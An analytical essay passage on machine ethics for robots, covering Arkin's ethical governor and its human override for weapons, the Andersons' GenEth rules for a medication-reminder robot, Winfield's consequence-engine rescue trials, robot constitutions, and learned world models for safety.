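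In a small test of the advisor, one of the experimenters played an inexperienced user in two missions, the cemetery and one based on video of a helicopter crew killing a wounded man. The advisor displayed the relevant rules both times. Later experiments would have to test whether such advice makes operators more likely to obey the law.

People can also overrule the governor during a mission. An override reverses its decision:

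| Governor's decision | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Robot cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | Robot can fire |
| Fire | No | Robot can fire |
| Fire | Yes | Robot cannot fire |

One operator can stop an attack at once, without giving a reason. In *Ethical Robots*, published in Communications of the ACM, Arkin compared this control to a big red button marked "don't shoot". To allow an attack that the governor has blocked, two people must enter separate codes, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must first read and tick off each rule that the attack would break, and the system notifies military lawyers. These steps also prevent an accident that the table would otherwise allow, in which an operator who tries to stop an attack just after the governor has blocked it presses the override and releases the weapons instead.

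Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wiser to leave out the permissive override, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing". A similar two-key rule requires special permission from two people to change the stored laws of war. These laws stay the same from one mission to the next, whereas the rules of engagement are expected to vary.

### Sharkey's objection and Arkin's answer

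Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, opposed the whole enterprise. In *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010) he warned that robots which choose their own targets could breach the humanitarian law principles of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians, and proportionality, which forbids attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage. He also feared that such robots would make it easier for security forces to extend targeted killings of doubtful legality.

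Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, applied the objection to Arkin's governor. He called it a "back-end system" that depended entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet developed. He overstated his case when he added that it had no inference engine, since the prototype contained a simple logic interpreter. But the interpreter only combined statements such as "the target is identified" and could not check whether they were true.

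Better cameras would solve only part of this problem. *Killing Made Easy* (Sharkey, 2012) pointed out that the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot" is useless to a computer without a precise definition of a civilian. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians mainly as people who are not combatants. When insurgents don't wear uniforms, a soldier has to judge what people intend. Sharkey gave two examples in which force would be wrong: children made to carry empty rifles, and insurgents burying their dead.

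The second example closely resembles the cemetery scenario, which the governor passed because the rule on cultural property applied to the cemetery. The rule would not have applied if the fighters had buried their dead in an open field, and the formula contains nothing about mourning.

Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem, reducing the civilian harm from an attack already decided on, and a hard one, deciding whether the attack is worth any civilian lives at all. Arkin's governor leaves most of the hard problem to people. A person rates the target's military importance from 1 to 5, and a table gives the level of civilian harm acceptable at each rating. The prototype's table was hypothetical, so the demonstration did not test anyone's judgement about what it should contain.

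Arkin conceded much of the point about distinction, writing with colleagues in a later overview that accurate identification of targets was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected machines to surpass people eventually because of faster processing, a wider range of sensors and data from many vantage points. Sharkey saw no evidence for this and suspected that judging such situations as well as a person does might be beyond any practical computation.

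Arkin's other answer was to limit where the robots would be used. He said in Robohub's *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017) that the prototype was never meant for the field, and that such systems should be used only for narrow tasks such as clearing buildings or countering snipers. He would restrict them to high-intensity fighting or wars between states, and keep them out of counter-insurgency. This narrows his disagreement with Sharkey, who allowed that robots might raise few new problems in a war where all enemy combatants wore clearly marked uniforms. But it also rules out counter-insurgency, the kind of war from which Arkin drew his survey of soldiers and his cemetery scenario.

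### Health care and the weapons talks

Arkin's group later adapted the governor for people with early Parkinson's disease. The disease can stiffen a patient's face, which hides the usual signs of emotion from a carer and harms their relationship. Arkin told Robohub that the new version takes its rules from occupational therapy guides instead of the laws of war. If the patient or carer starts shouting or begins to leave the room, the robot steps in to calm things down. In early 2017 the group was testing it with people aged 50 or older, but not yet with patients. Arkin said the hard part was recognising when someone's dignity was at risk, so perception was still a problem in the new setting.

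Governments have still not agreed on rules for autonomous weapons. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on these weapons on 29 October 2026. Three weeks later, a conference of the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, and *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) reported that the United States and Russia were among the states opposed. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, while most governments at the conference held that this law was not designed for automated targeting.

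The states agreed instead to have a group of government experts draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cited activists' reports that armed drones that can strike targets independently were already in use in a few conflict zones, though not yet widely.

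## Ethicists' verdicts: a robot that reminds patients to take medicine

Arkin could take his rules from the laws of war, which governments had already written down. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, chose a problem with no written rules. A robot reminds a patient to take a medicine, and the patient refuses. The robot can accept the refusal or notify an overseer, usually a doctor. The Andersons collected cases in which they believed ethicists agree on the right choice, and had a computer find a rule that fits those cases.

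The robot has three prima facie duties that conflict: to prevent harm, to do the patient good, and to respect her autonomy, meaning her right to decide about her own treatment. Susan Anderson pointed out in UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* that Ross's theory has no principle for deciding which duty should win. The Andersons wanted to use machine learning to find one.

The Andersons began with a dilemma for human health workers, which they recalled in the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). A competent adult has turned down a recommended treatment, and the health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons scored each option on each duty from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction). They trained a program on four of the 18 possible cases, and it learned that the worker should try again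 if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or sacrifice a large benefit. The rule also gave the answers they considered correct in the other 14 cases.

### How GenEth learns a rule

Anderson and Anderson (2013), in *GENETH*, described GenEth, a more flexible program that learns rules in a dialogue with an ethicist. The earlier program needed a fixed list of duties and a fixed scale, but GenEth starts with neither and adds them as the cases require.

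To turn a choice between two actions into a case, GenEth subtracts one action's scores from the other's. Suppose a patient will come to harm if she misses a dose. Notifying the doctor satisfies the duty to prevent harm (+1) but violates her autonomy (−1), and leaving her alone does the reverse:

| | Preventing harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Leave alone | −1 | 0 | 1 |
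| Difference | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The case is therefore (2, 0, −2). Notifying is better than leaving her alone by 2 on harm and worse by 2 on autonomy.

This was the first case in the Andersons' demonstration, and the ethicist's verdict was to notify. At that point harm was the only duty in the system. GenEth also created the reverse case, with a harm difference of −2, as an example of a wrong choice. It began with a rule that accepted both cases, "harm difference at least −2", then raised the threshold to −1, which was enough for the rule to accept only the right choice.

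In the next case, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the ethicist judged that the robot should leave him alone. The ethicist had mentioned only the duty of benefit, and notifying scored better on it. GenEth requires the preferred action to do better on at least one duty, so it prompted the ethicist for another consideration, and the ethicist added autonomy.

The medicine in the third case would get rid of debilitating symptoms, and the ethicist wanted the robot to notify. But the scores were identical to those in the comfort case, where the ethicist had given the opposite verdict. GenEth reported the contradiction, and the ethicist resolved it by extending the benefit scale from ±1 to ±2.

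| What the medicine would do | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | 2 | 0 | −2 | Notify |
| Make the patient slightly more comfortable | 0 | 2 | −2 | Leave alone |
| Remove debilitating symptoms | 0 | 4 | −2 | Notify |

One set of thresholds often cannot accept all the right choices and reject all the wrong ones. GenEth then adds another clause with thresholds of its own, and an action needs to satisfy only one clause. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, published the resulting rule for medication reminders. Writing Δ for a difference, notifying is preferable to not notifying if

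Δharm ≥ 1, or
Δbenefit ≥ 3, or
Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1.

The case (2, 0, −2) satisfies the harm clause, so the robot notifies the doctor. In the case (0, 1, −2), notifying would bring a slight benefit with the same loss of autonomy. The harm difference is below 1 and the benefit difference is below 3. The clause with three conditions fails too, because the autonomy difference of −2 is less than −1, so the robot leaves the patient alone.

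The last clause in effect lets the robot respect a refusal as long as this does not allow serious harm or sacrifice a large benefit. To test whether leaving the patient alone is preferable to notifying, the robot reverses the signs, so (0, 1, −2) becomes (0, −1, 2), which meets all three conditions. If harm is at stake, (2, 0, −2) becomes (−2, 0, 2), which fails the condition on harm.

### The Nao robot and EthEl

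The Andersons put their rule into Nao, a toddler-sized humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics, and described it in *Robot Be Good*, published in Scientific American in October 2010. Nao could find the patient, walk over with the medicine, talk to her, and email the overseer. To the Andersons' knowledge, it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to decide its actions. It used the principle learned from the health workers' dilemma because GenEth did not yet exist. GenEth later produced a rule that gave equivalent answers.

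Before the robot starts work, a physician enters:

- the time to take the medicine,
- the most harm that missing it could do, and how long that harm would take to develop,
- the most good it could do, and how long before the patient loses that benefit.

The robot uses these figures to update its scores as time passes. As harm approaches or a benefit diminishes, the scores for reminding the patient rise and those for waiting fall. The robot reminds the patient once its principle favours doing so. If the patient refuses, the robot compares notifying the overseer with not notifying in the same way, and sends an email only when the patient could be harmed or lose a considerable benefit. It therefore acts much sooner on a drug the patient needs within the hour than on one that can wait until evening.

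Under the original principle, a health worker was to try again only if the patient's decision was not fully autonomous, for example because of fear or a misunderstanding. The robot's version assumes a competent adult and drops that condition. When a patient declines the drug, the robot will report her to her doctor even if she fully understands the risk. The Andersons had treated notifying the overseer as the counterpart of trying again, but telling a third party about a refusal seems more intrusive than repeating a question.

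Their own later scores support this view. In the slides Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, scored a newer Nao's six possible actions on seven duties, four of which made a difference in their example:

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for use | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
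| Engage with patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot chooses to remind the patient, the only action that meets its commitments. Notifying the overseer reduces the patient's autonomy twice as much as warning the patient does. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) later described a simulated and a real version of such a robot.

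The Andersons imagined a finished machine called EthEl, short for ethical elder care robot. EthEl charges its battery in a corner of a care home until its duty to do good outweighs its duty to maintain itself, then goes round offering help. When a resident in distress asks for a nurse, EthEl interrupts its round to find one. Another resident, busy talking, puts off taking a pill that would make him more comfortable, and EthEl accepts the delay. Later, when he is at risk of considerable pain and ignores a second reminder, EthEl tells a nurse. The Andersons thought ranking actions was better than using a veto like Arkin's mainly because it allowed the robot to set out to help people.

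### Reasons for a choice

A robot that ranks actions with an explicit rule can also explain its choice. The software can identify the clause that decided the choice and trace it to the cases from which GenEth learned it. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes this as justification by analogy.

If the patient in the (2, 0, −2) case asks why the robot emailed her doctor, the robot could answer that notifying scored at least 1 higher on preventing harm. It could support this with the case in which a patient would be harmed by missing a dose and the ethicist chose to notify. For the patient in the (0, 1, −2) case, it could cite the clause with three conditions and the case about comfort.

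This is a better answer than scores alone, because it links the robot's choice to a judgement that a person made and others can examine. If a verdict looks wrong, engineers can also find the case responsible, correct it and run the learning again. But if a patient thinks the ethicist judged the original case wrongly, the robot can't offer any further argument, because it has only the verdicts to cite.

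### The Ethical Turing Test

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) used what they called an Ethical Turing Test to find out whether other ethicists would accept GenEth's rules. Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine's intelligence by its answers, which avoids having to define intelligence. The Andersons likewise compared a machine's choices in dilemmas with an ethicist's, and the machine passed if a significant number matched.

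Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about four subjects: medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and cars that can take over from their drivers. Of their 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched GenEth's. Individual ethicists' agreement with it ranged from 75% to 100%. All five agreed with GenEth on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

The 88% agreement rate is weaker evidence than it appears. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with GenEth every time. Without that person, the rate is 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also cases that GenEth had learned from, and its method guarantees that it reproduces those verdicts. Agreement on these questions shows that outside ethicists share the project's verdicts, but only the remaining 11 questions tested whether the rules extend to new cases.

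The Andersons expected to improve the score by rewording the questions to make the ethically relevant features clearer. That might well work, but the person describing the situation would then have done more of the moral reasoning. A robot in a care home does not receive carefully worded descriptions of its situations. The test covered GenEth's rules but not the sensors and software that would have to supply the scores those rules use.

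Asking so few questions can also leave serious gaps undetected. Under GenEth's rule for cars, learned from six cases, an action is preferable if it does better at keeping the car in its lane or, under a separate clause, at preventing imminent harm to people. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car could take control and steer back. Taking control is preferable under the lane clause, and leaving the driver alone is preferable under the harm clause. The rule therefore ranks the two actions as equal, and the Andersons' scheme allows the machine to choose either. The Andersons acknowledged that the rule did not cover everything such a car would have to deal with and that more cases would refine it, but somebody has to think of those cases first.

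### When ethicists disagree

The Andersons argued that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree, and that if ethicists can't reach a consensus about a whole area of work, it would be unwise to let autonomous systems operate there. They expected this to exclude less than one might fear, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. The test gives this some support, since the most contested subject was whether to press a patient who refuses treatment, which the Andersons thought an unlikely job for a machine.

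Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, replied that a machine may have to choose, and that "not making a choice is itself a choice". If ethicists disagree about whether the medication robot should email the doctor, for example, it will still either send the email or not. The Andersons can answer that nobody should install the robot where such cases are common. But a hard case can also arise in an otherwise uncontroversial job, and the designer then needs a default without a consensus to support it.

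Hooker and Kim also doubted that ethicists' verdicts were good evidence. Studies have found that moral intuitions shift with irrelevant details of a situation, and Hooker and Kim claimed that professional ethicists' intuitions do not differ significantly from other people's. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect, as they admitted in a footnote, because the review they cited was about whether ethicists behave as they say people should. They proposed deriving rules from consistency instead, which requires that a person's reasons for an action still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acts the same way.

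Hooker and Kim also objected to how the Andersons score autonomy. If a company had an innocent manager sent to prison to benefit ten thousand shareholders, they argued, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to forbid it, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This assumes that the system adds up the scores, which GenEth does not do. GenEth could learn a clause that requires a minimum level of autonomy however large the benefit. But the benefit clause in the published medication rule has no such minimum, so a large enough benefit always overrides autonomy. The objection therefore holds against that rule, though perhaps not against the method.

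Susan Anderson has since given public opinion a role. In the 2021 interview she still wanted applied ethicists to lead, because they "have an expertise that others lack", but she had changed her mind about driverless cars. She had previously thought that machines should not operate where they would have to make life-and-death decisions. She now believed that driverless cars would cause fewer deaths than human drivers, and that the public might accept them if the majority's view determined what the cars should do when someone could die. She thought this still left such decisions to people, who would set the rules and be responsible for the results.

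### Who picks the cases and the scores

Few people were involved in making these rules, although the phrase "a consensus of ethicists" suggests a large group. According to Hooker and Kim, the Andersons took the correct answers for their medical cases from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. The Andersons assumed that other bioethicists would agree. In GenEth, the user decides which considerations matter and how strongly each is present.

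The scores are not independent evidence for the verdicts either, because when the comfort case and the symptoms case contradicted each other, the ethicist kept both verdicts and changed the scale until the scores fitted them. The Andersons compared their method to the philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and judgements about cases until they are consistent. This is a reasonable way to make one's views explicit, but it cannot show that they were right to begin with.

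Once the robot is at work, the physician has the most influence over its choices. The physician enters whether a missed dose would be a small loss or a considerable one, and this determines whether the robot accepts a refusal. The patient enters nothing, so if she cares more about staying alert than about being free of pain, the robot will take this into account only if her doctor does.

### Robots with written constitutions

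Roboticists have recently returned to written principles, but without the numbers. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave robots a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. A vision-language model, an AI model that processes both images and text, checks proposed actions against these rules. The robot rejects actions that break them, so the constitution acts as a veto, like Arkin's governor.

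Sermanet and colleagues based their rules on AI-generated material rather than ethicists' verdicts. They used AI models to generate undesirable situations from pictures of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries, and to write rules based on such material. An automatic process then added nuance to rules that were too blunt. The team also released the ASIMOV benchmark, a large collection of such situations for testing whether a model's judgements about safe and desirable behaviour match people's. With the best of the generated constitutions, the match was 84.3%, higher than with no constitution or with constitutions written by people. Google DeepMind released an upgraded benchmark, which includes video, with its Gemini Robotics 1.5 models in September 2025.

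The figure is close to GenEth's 88%, but the two tests have little in common. GenEth answered 28 questions, most of them familiar, after a person supplied the scores. The models judged a much larger and more varied set of situations and had to identify the dangers in each without a person's help.

The newer method removes the main practical obstacle to the Andersons' approach, the need for someone to convert every situation into numbers. But it also gives up much of what they valued, because anyone can check by hand why (0, 1, −2) leads the robot to leave a patient alone, whereas a model's reading of a sentence such as "do not harm people" depends on training that nobody can inspect in that way. Michael Anderson made a similar complaint about deep learning in 2021, when he said that systems which arise "in a black-box fashion from non-vetted data" would make it difficult ever to guarantee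 ethical behaviour.

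## Laboratory trials: robots that simulate consequences

GenEth could compare two actions only after a person had scored them. Winfield, Blum and Liu wanted a robot that would score actions itself by simulating the consequences of each one. In a Robohub post of November 2013, Winfield recalled writing two years earlier, in an introductory book on robotics, that robots cannot be ethical. He said he had since "completely changed" his mind, and he credited Michael Fisher, a long-term collaborator who had kept arguing that the problem deserved serious thought.

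### How the consequence engine works

The design draws on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Some animals can learn only by trying actions out, and a bad action may kill them. Dennett gave the name "Popperian" to a creature that tests actions in an internal model first and discards the bad ones. Winfield (2014), in *Robots with Internal Models*, argued that a robot could do this with the simulation software that engineers already used to develop robots. Each round of the consequence engine goes as follows:

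1. A tracking system supplies the positions and movements of the robot and of anyone nearby, and the engine sets up its simulation to match.
2. The engine simulates the robot carrying out one possible action while the others continue on their way.
3. An evaluator scores the danger to the robot and to each of the others.
4. The engine returns the simulation to its starting state and tries the next action.
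5. When it has tried them all, a set of safety and ethical rules weights the actions, and the controller's action selection makes the final choice.

The robot can still operate without the engine.

In the hole example, the rule selects the collision because it gives the person a danger score of 4, while the other actions give her a score of 10. If nobody else were there, the rule would output the two actions that are safe for the robot, turning left and standing still. The controller would then probably turn the robot left, because standing still would not bring it closer to its goal.

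As written, the rule can allow the robot to drive into the hole. Suppose the person is walking away from the hole, so that the only danger to her is a collision if the robot turns right. Turning right then has a danger score of 4 for her, and the other three actions score 0. Because these scores are not all equal, the rule leaves out the robot's own safety and outputs all three actions that score 0, including driving straight into the hole. The rule needs a tie-break in favour of the robot's own safety.

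Winfield argued that an engine which only rules actions out cannot make a robot less safe. If it wrongly rejects a safe action, the robot is more cautious than it needs to be. If it wrongly passes an unsafe one, the controller may choose that action, but it would have done so without the engine too. The argument fails when both mistakes happen together. If the engine wrongly rejects a safe left turn and wrongly passes the way ahead, a controller that would have turned left may drive into the hole instead. The argument also does not cover rescues. A robot that deliberately runs into people to save them from a predicted danger can hurt someone who was never in danger, and without the engine it would have had no reason to run into them.

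The engine's logic always gives the same output for the same input, so Winfield expected computer scientists could formally verify it. He and two colleagues tried to do so in 2015.

### Thirty actions in half a second

A moving robot has little time to run simulations. Winfield pointed to ECCE-Robot, a humanoid whose internal simulation ran at about a quarter of real time on a workstation. At that speed, simulating the next ten seconds takes forty seconds. A cruder simulation is faster, but its predictions may not match what the real robot does.

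The Bristol group chose small wheeled robots and a simple simulator called Stage, which ran about 600 times faster than real time. The engine started a new round every half second, so Winfield and colleagues could calculate how many actions it had time for:

0.5 s × 600 = 300 simulated seconds
300 s ÷ 10 s per action = 30 actions

Ten seconds was far enough ahead for the robot to travel up to a metre and for the others to travel 70 centimetres.

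The group divided a square metre around the hole and the goal into a grid of 6 by 5 points, some of them inside the hole, and treated moving to each point as one action. This gave 30 actions, too many to write danger scores for by hand as in the table for the hole. The engine instead scored the points with potential functions, which assign a number to every location so that the robot can head for the best nearby value.

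One function drew the robot towards its goal. A stronger one drew it towards another robot, but only when the simulation predicted that the other robot was in imminent danger. The engine added the two functions at each grid point, and the safety and ethical rules then accounted for the predicted danger to all the robots.

Winfield and colleagues wrote that the second function was not strictly necessary but made the robot react much faster. It also gave the robot part of the answer, because the designers had built in the advice to approach whoever was in danger. In the table, the robot chooses the collision because the person's predicted outcome is better, without any advance instruction that a rescue involves approaching her.

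### The e-puck trials

The group used e-pucks, two-wheeled robots about seven centimetres across. The robot with the engine was called A, after Asimov. The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres, and the hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only as coordinates in A's software. A second e-puck, H, acted as a proxy human. It drove forward and used infra-red sensors to avoid obstacles, but it had no information about the hole.

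In the first trial, A was alone, and the group placed A's goal so that the direct route ran through the hole. A went round the hole every time.

The second trial added H, which headed for the hole. Robot A set off on its usual route and turned to intercept H when the simulation predicted that H would fall in. In one typical run, A changed course after about four seconds, reached H less than two seconds later, and arrived at its own goal at 14.8 seconds. It saved H in every run, though Winfield and colleagues did not say how many there were.

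A moved close enough to H to trigger H's own obstacle avoidance, which turned H away from danger without A pushing it. The rescue therefore depended on H swerving, which a pedestrian looking at her phone might not do.

The group then added another proxy human, H2, so that both were heading for the hole from the same distance. Winfield and colleagues had felt that the paper needed more than a report that the robot worked. Over 33 runs, the results were:

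| Proxy humans saved | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 42% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

A therefore saved at least one robot in 58% of runs. It had enough time to save one in the other runs too, but it dithered, as Winfield put it. The videos showed A starting towards one robot, detecting the danger to the other, turning towards that one, and then continuing to change direction until it was too late.

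The robot dithered because its engine kept no record of what it had chosen half a second earlier. When H and H2 were in equal danger, a tiny change in position was enough to reverse the choice. The same lack of memory had helped in the second trial. A's simulation assumed that H would travel in a straight line at a constant speed, which was never quite true, and each new round corrected the error. A robot that kept to its original prediction would have dithered less but might have missed H.

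Random variation accounts for the successes. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so in some runs the engine predicted danger for one proxy human a round earlier than for the other. A then had only one robot to save, as in the second trial, and if it finished quickly it sometimes had time for the second. The 58% figure therefore depends on how evenly the group balanced the dilemma. A might have failed every time if the start had been perfectly symmetrical and there had been no random variation, and it would have succeeded more often if the start had been less even.

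A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had already dealt with this problem in *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot facing two equally bad outcomes picks one at random and sticks to it. Winfield and colleagues had deliberately left out any rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought ethicists should write it. That is a good reason not to program a preference for, say, children over adults, but a weaker one for not making the robot finish a rescue it has begun, since hardly any ethical theory would favour saving nobody over saving either one.

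These trials tested the robot's choices under very favourable conditions. An overhead tracking system supplied the positions of all the robots, so A did not have to recognise the other robots. The simulation and the engine ran on a laptop connected to A by wi-fi, because the e-puck's own computer was too weak. The group had also programmed the arena's layout into the simulation, so A could not have responded to a new obstacle or a second hole. And H was a robot with a simple controller that the group had written, so it was much easier to predict than a person.

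### Whether the robot is ethical

In a 2015 Robohub article, Winfield judged the robot "not very" ethical. He wrote that a simulation can estimate consequences, but he found it much harder to see how to build a robot that acts from duty or has virtues. He called the robot an "ethical zombie" because its program compels each choice.

Robot A's behaviour resembles Asimov's First Law only in a limited way. It acts to prevent harm, but it considers only falls and collisions, and it treats a person as an object moving in a straight line. It also cannot ask whether the person wants its help. In his 2013 post, Winfield argued that even minimal ethics of this sort could help people trust a robot. Whether they should trust it depends on how well it predicts consequences, and his group's next robots were a more demanding test of that ability.

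### The Ethical Layer

Vanderelst and Winfield's architecture, published online in 2017 and in a journal issue dated 2018, uses the same approach on humanoid robots. It is inspired by the simulation theory of cognition, which holds that people think by running the brain processes they use for acting and perceiving, without moving. On this theory, a person decides whether to jump a stream by mentally rehearsing the jump. Vanderelst and Winfield presented simulation as an addition to designs, such as Arkin's, that check actions against logical rules.

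Their Ethical Layer has two parts. The Simulation Module uses models of the robot, the person and the world to predict how each possible action would affect the robot and the person. The Evaluation Module combines these predictions into one score per action. In principle, the layer can assess a goal, such as delivering a package, as well as a single movement, by working out which movements the goal would require. Vanderelst and Winfield cited research suggesting that people weigh no more than two or three strategies at a time, and concluded that a robot might need only a few options too.

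They tested the layer with two Nao robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. One robot had the layer and the other was the proxy human. Two small tables marked places A and B, and the experimenters designated one place as dangerous. The proxy human could give a spoken order to go to either place.

About once a second, the robot used the direction of the proxy human's gaze to estimate where the proxy human was heading. It considered up to five destinations for itself: A, B, and three points where it might block the proxy human's path. It discarded any point it could not reach first. The robot was more than twice as fast as the proxy human, which gave it more chances to intercept.

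The safety of either robot depends on its predicted final distance d, in metres, from the dangerous place:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This is about 0.08 at the dangerous place itself, 0.5 at 25 centimetres, and close to 1 beyond half a metre. The score for an action is then:

- the person's safety, if that is 0.75 or less;
- otherwise, the robot's own safety + 0.75 × obedience, where obedience is 1 for following an order, −1 for ignoring one, and 0 if there was no order.

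The person's safety score passes 0.75 at about 36 centimetres, so the robot considers its own safety and its orders only when it predicts that the person will stay at least that far away. To prevent needless switching, the layer imposes the best action only if it scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best.

Four experiments of five trials each tested whether the robot would follow Asimov's three laws in order of priority: protecting people, then obeying them, then protecting itself.

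| Dangerous place | Proxy human | Order to robot | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Stands still | None | Went to A, although its original goal was B |
| B | Stands still | Go to B | Went to B |
| A | Walks to A | None | Blocked the way, then went to B |
| A | Walks to A | Go to B | Blocked the way first, then went to B |

The robot walked into danger when ordered to because the formula gave that choice the higher score. Going to B scored 0.08 for safety plus 0.75 for obedience, a total of 0.83. Going to A scored 1 for safety minus 0.75 for disobedience, a total of 0.25.

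Vanderelst and Winfield intended the formula to put the person's safety first, but it doesn't always. Suppose nobody has given an order, and the robot can stop the person only by standing on the dangerous spot. The person would then stop half a metre away and be safe, so the score is the robot's safety, 0.08. If the robot does nothing, the person walks to the dangerous spot and the score is the person's safety, also 0.08. Asimov's First Law requires the rescue, but the formula gives both actions the same score. This didn't happen in the experiments because the robot could block the path further from the danger.

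The layer's model of a person consists of four assumptions: people walk straight to their goal, they are less safe near the danger, they stop when a robot comes within half a metre, and they like the robot to follow their orders. All four were true of the proxy human, more or less by design. Vanderelst and Winfield thought modelling people was perhaps the hardest part of the design, but expected that a robot with a narrow job would need only a narrow model. Their example was RIBA, a nursing robot that estimates a person's comfort while lifting them out of bed.

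### Learned world models

The Bristol robots relied on simulations that people had written for one arena. Many robots in 2025 and 2026 instead use world models, which are neural networks trained on recordings to predict what will follow an action. Engineers no longer have to describe every object in advance, which removes one of the main limits of the e-puck trials.

Speed was at first a serious problem. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a world model that planned the movements of robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its robot training data. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, reports that the model took about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable model that generates full images took about four minutes. The e-puck's engine simulated 30 actions in half a second, although in a far simpler world.

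In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) reduced the delay to 32 milliseconds. Their robot arm plans a short series of movements, and its world model generates a rough picture of the result. A small separate network called Safe-Guard estimates the risk from that picture, the current camera views and the planned movements, and it can veto the plan, like Arkin's governor. If the risk is low, the arm goes ahead. Otherwise it backs away and tries again.

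Safe-Guard learned from about 25,000 short recordings of movements, in simulation and on a real arm, of which 7,392 were hazardous. Most of the hazard types involve objects, such as collisions and dropped items, but the team also included knives moving towards a person's hand. In 400 simulated trials, Safe-Guard reduced the share with a hazardous event from 27.0% to 10.8%. Without predicted pictures, the share was 16.8%, so looking ahead accounts for a good part of the improvement. On a real arm, in situations the team set up to be hazardous, the number of hazardous runs fell from 43 out of 60 to 6.

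The simulated trials involved blocks, mugs and objects that one arm passed to the other, so the fall to 10.8% is weak evidence about harm to people. The knife cases are more relevant, and general-purpose AI models did poorly on them. On a 300-question test of all the hazard types, where guessing would score 50%, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.3%, and Safe-Guard scored 94.2%. The general models had no special training for the test and did not receive the predicted pictures. Shan and colleagues found that in the knife questions, the general models responded to the presence of the knife rather than the position of the hand.

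Hu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *NavThinker*, tackled a problem much closer to the one at the hole. Their robot moves among pedestrians, and at each step its world model predicts the results of going forward, turning left, turning right and stopping. In simulated buildings, the rate of collisions with people was 47.33% without these predictions and 39.09% with the full system. The robot reached its goal in 43.36% of attempts without the predictions and 59.46% with the full system.

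Those collision rates would be intolerable in a real building, though the benchmark is deliberately difficult. An older method with fixed collision-avoidance rules did almost as well on collisions, at 39.77%, but reached its goal only 37.44% of the time. Look-ahead mainly helped the robot reach its goal more often without hitting more people. Hu and colleagues also ran the system on a real four-legged robot, which walked around a group of people and kept a safe distance. As with the e-puck, a separate computer made the predictions.

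World models can also reveal dangers before a robot goes near anyone. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team adapted a video generator to show what a robot would do in scenes edited to include hazards. In one scene, an operator tells the robot, "Quick, grab the red block!", while a person's hand is close to the block. The generated video showed the gripper touching the hand. When the team recreated the scene with props, the real robot did the same.

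The team compared the simulator with more than 1,600 real trials on ordinary and altered tasks. It ranked different versions of the robot's software accurately but underestimated how often they would succeed. The team did not check the safety scenes on this scale and reproduced only selected examples. The videos covered eight seconds, slightly less than the e-puck's ten. Objects sometimes appeared spontaneously in them while the gripper was handling something else.

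A more worrying error is predicting success for an action that will fail. A model may do this because robots' training recordings mostly show tasks going well. In one case in *MiraBench* (2026), a robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a video of a clean lift. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports tests on a physical arm. When the model had trained further only on successful examples, 90% of its predictions for failed actions looked like successes. Adding failures that researchers had deliberately produced and checked reduced this to 33%.

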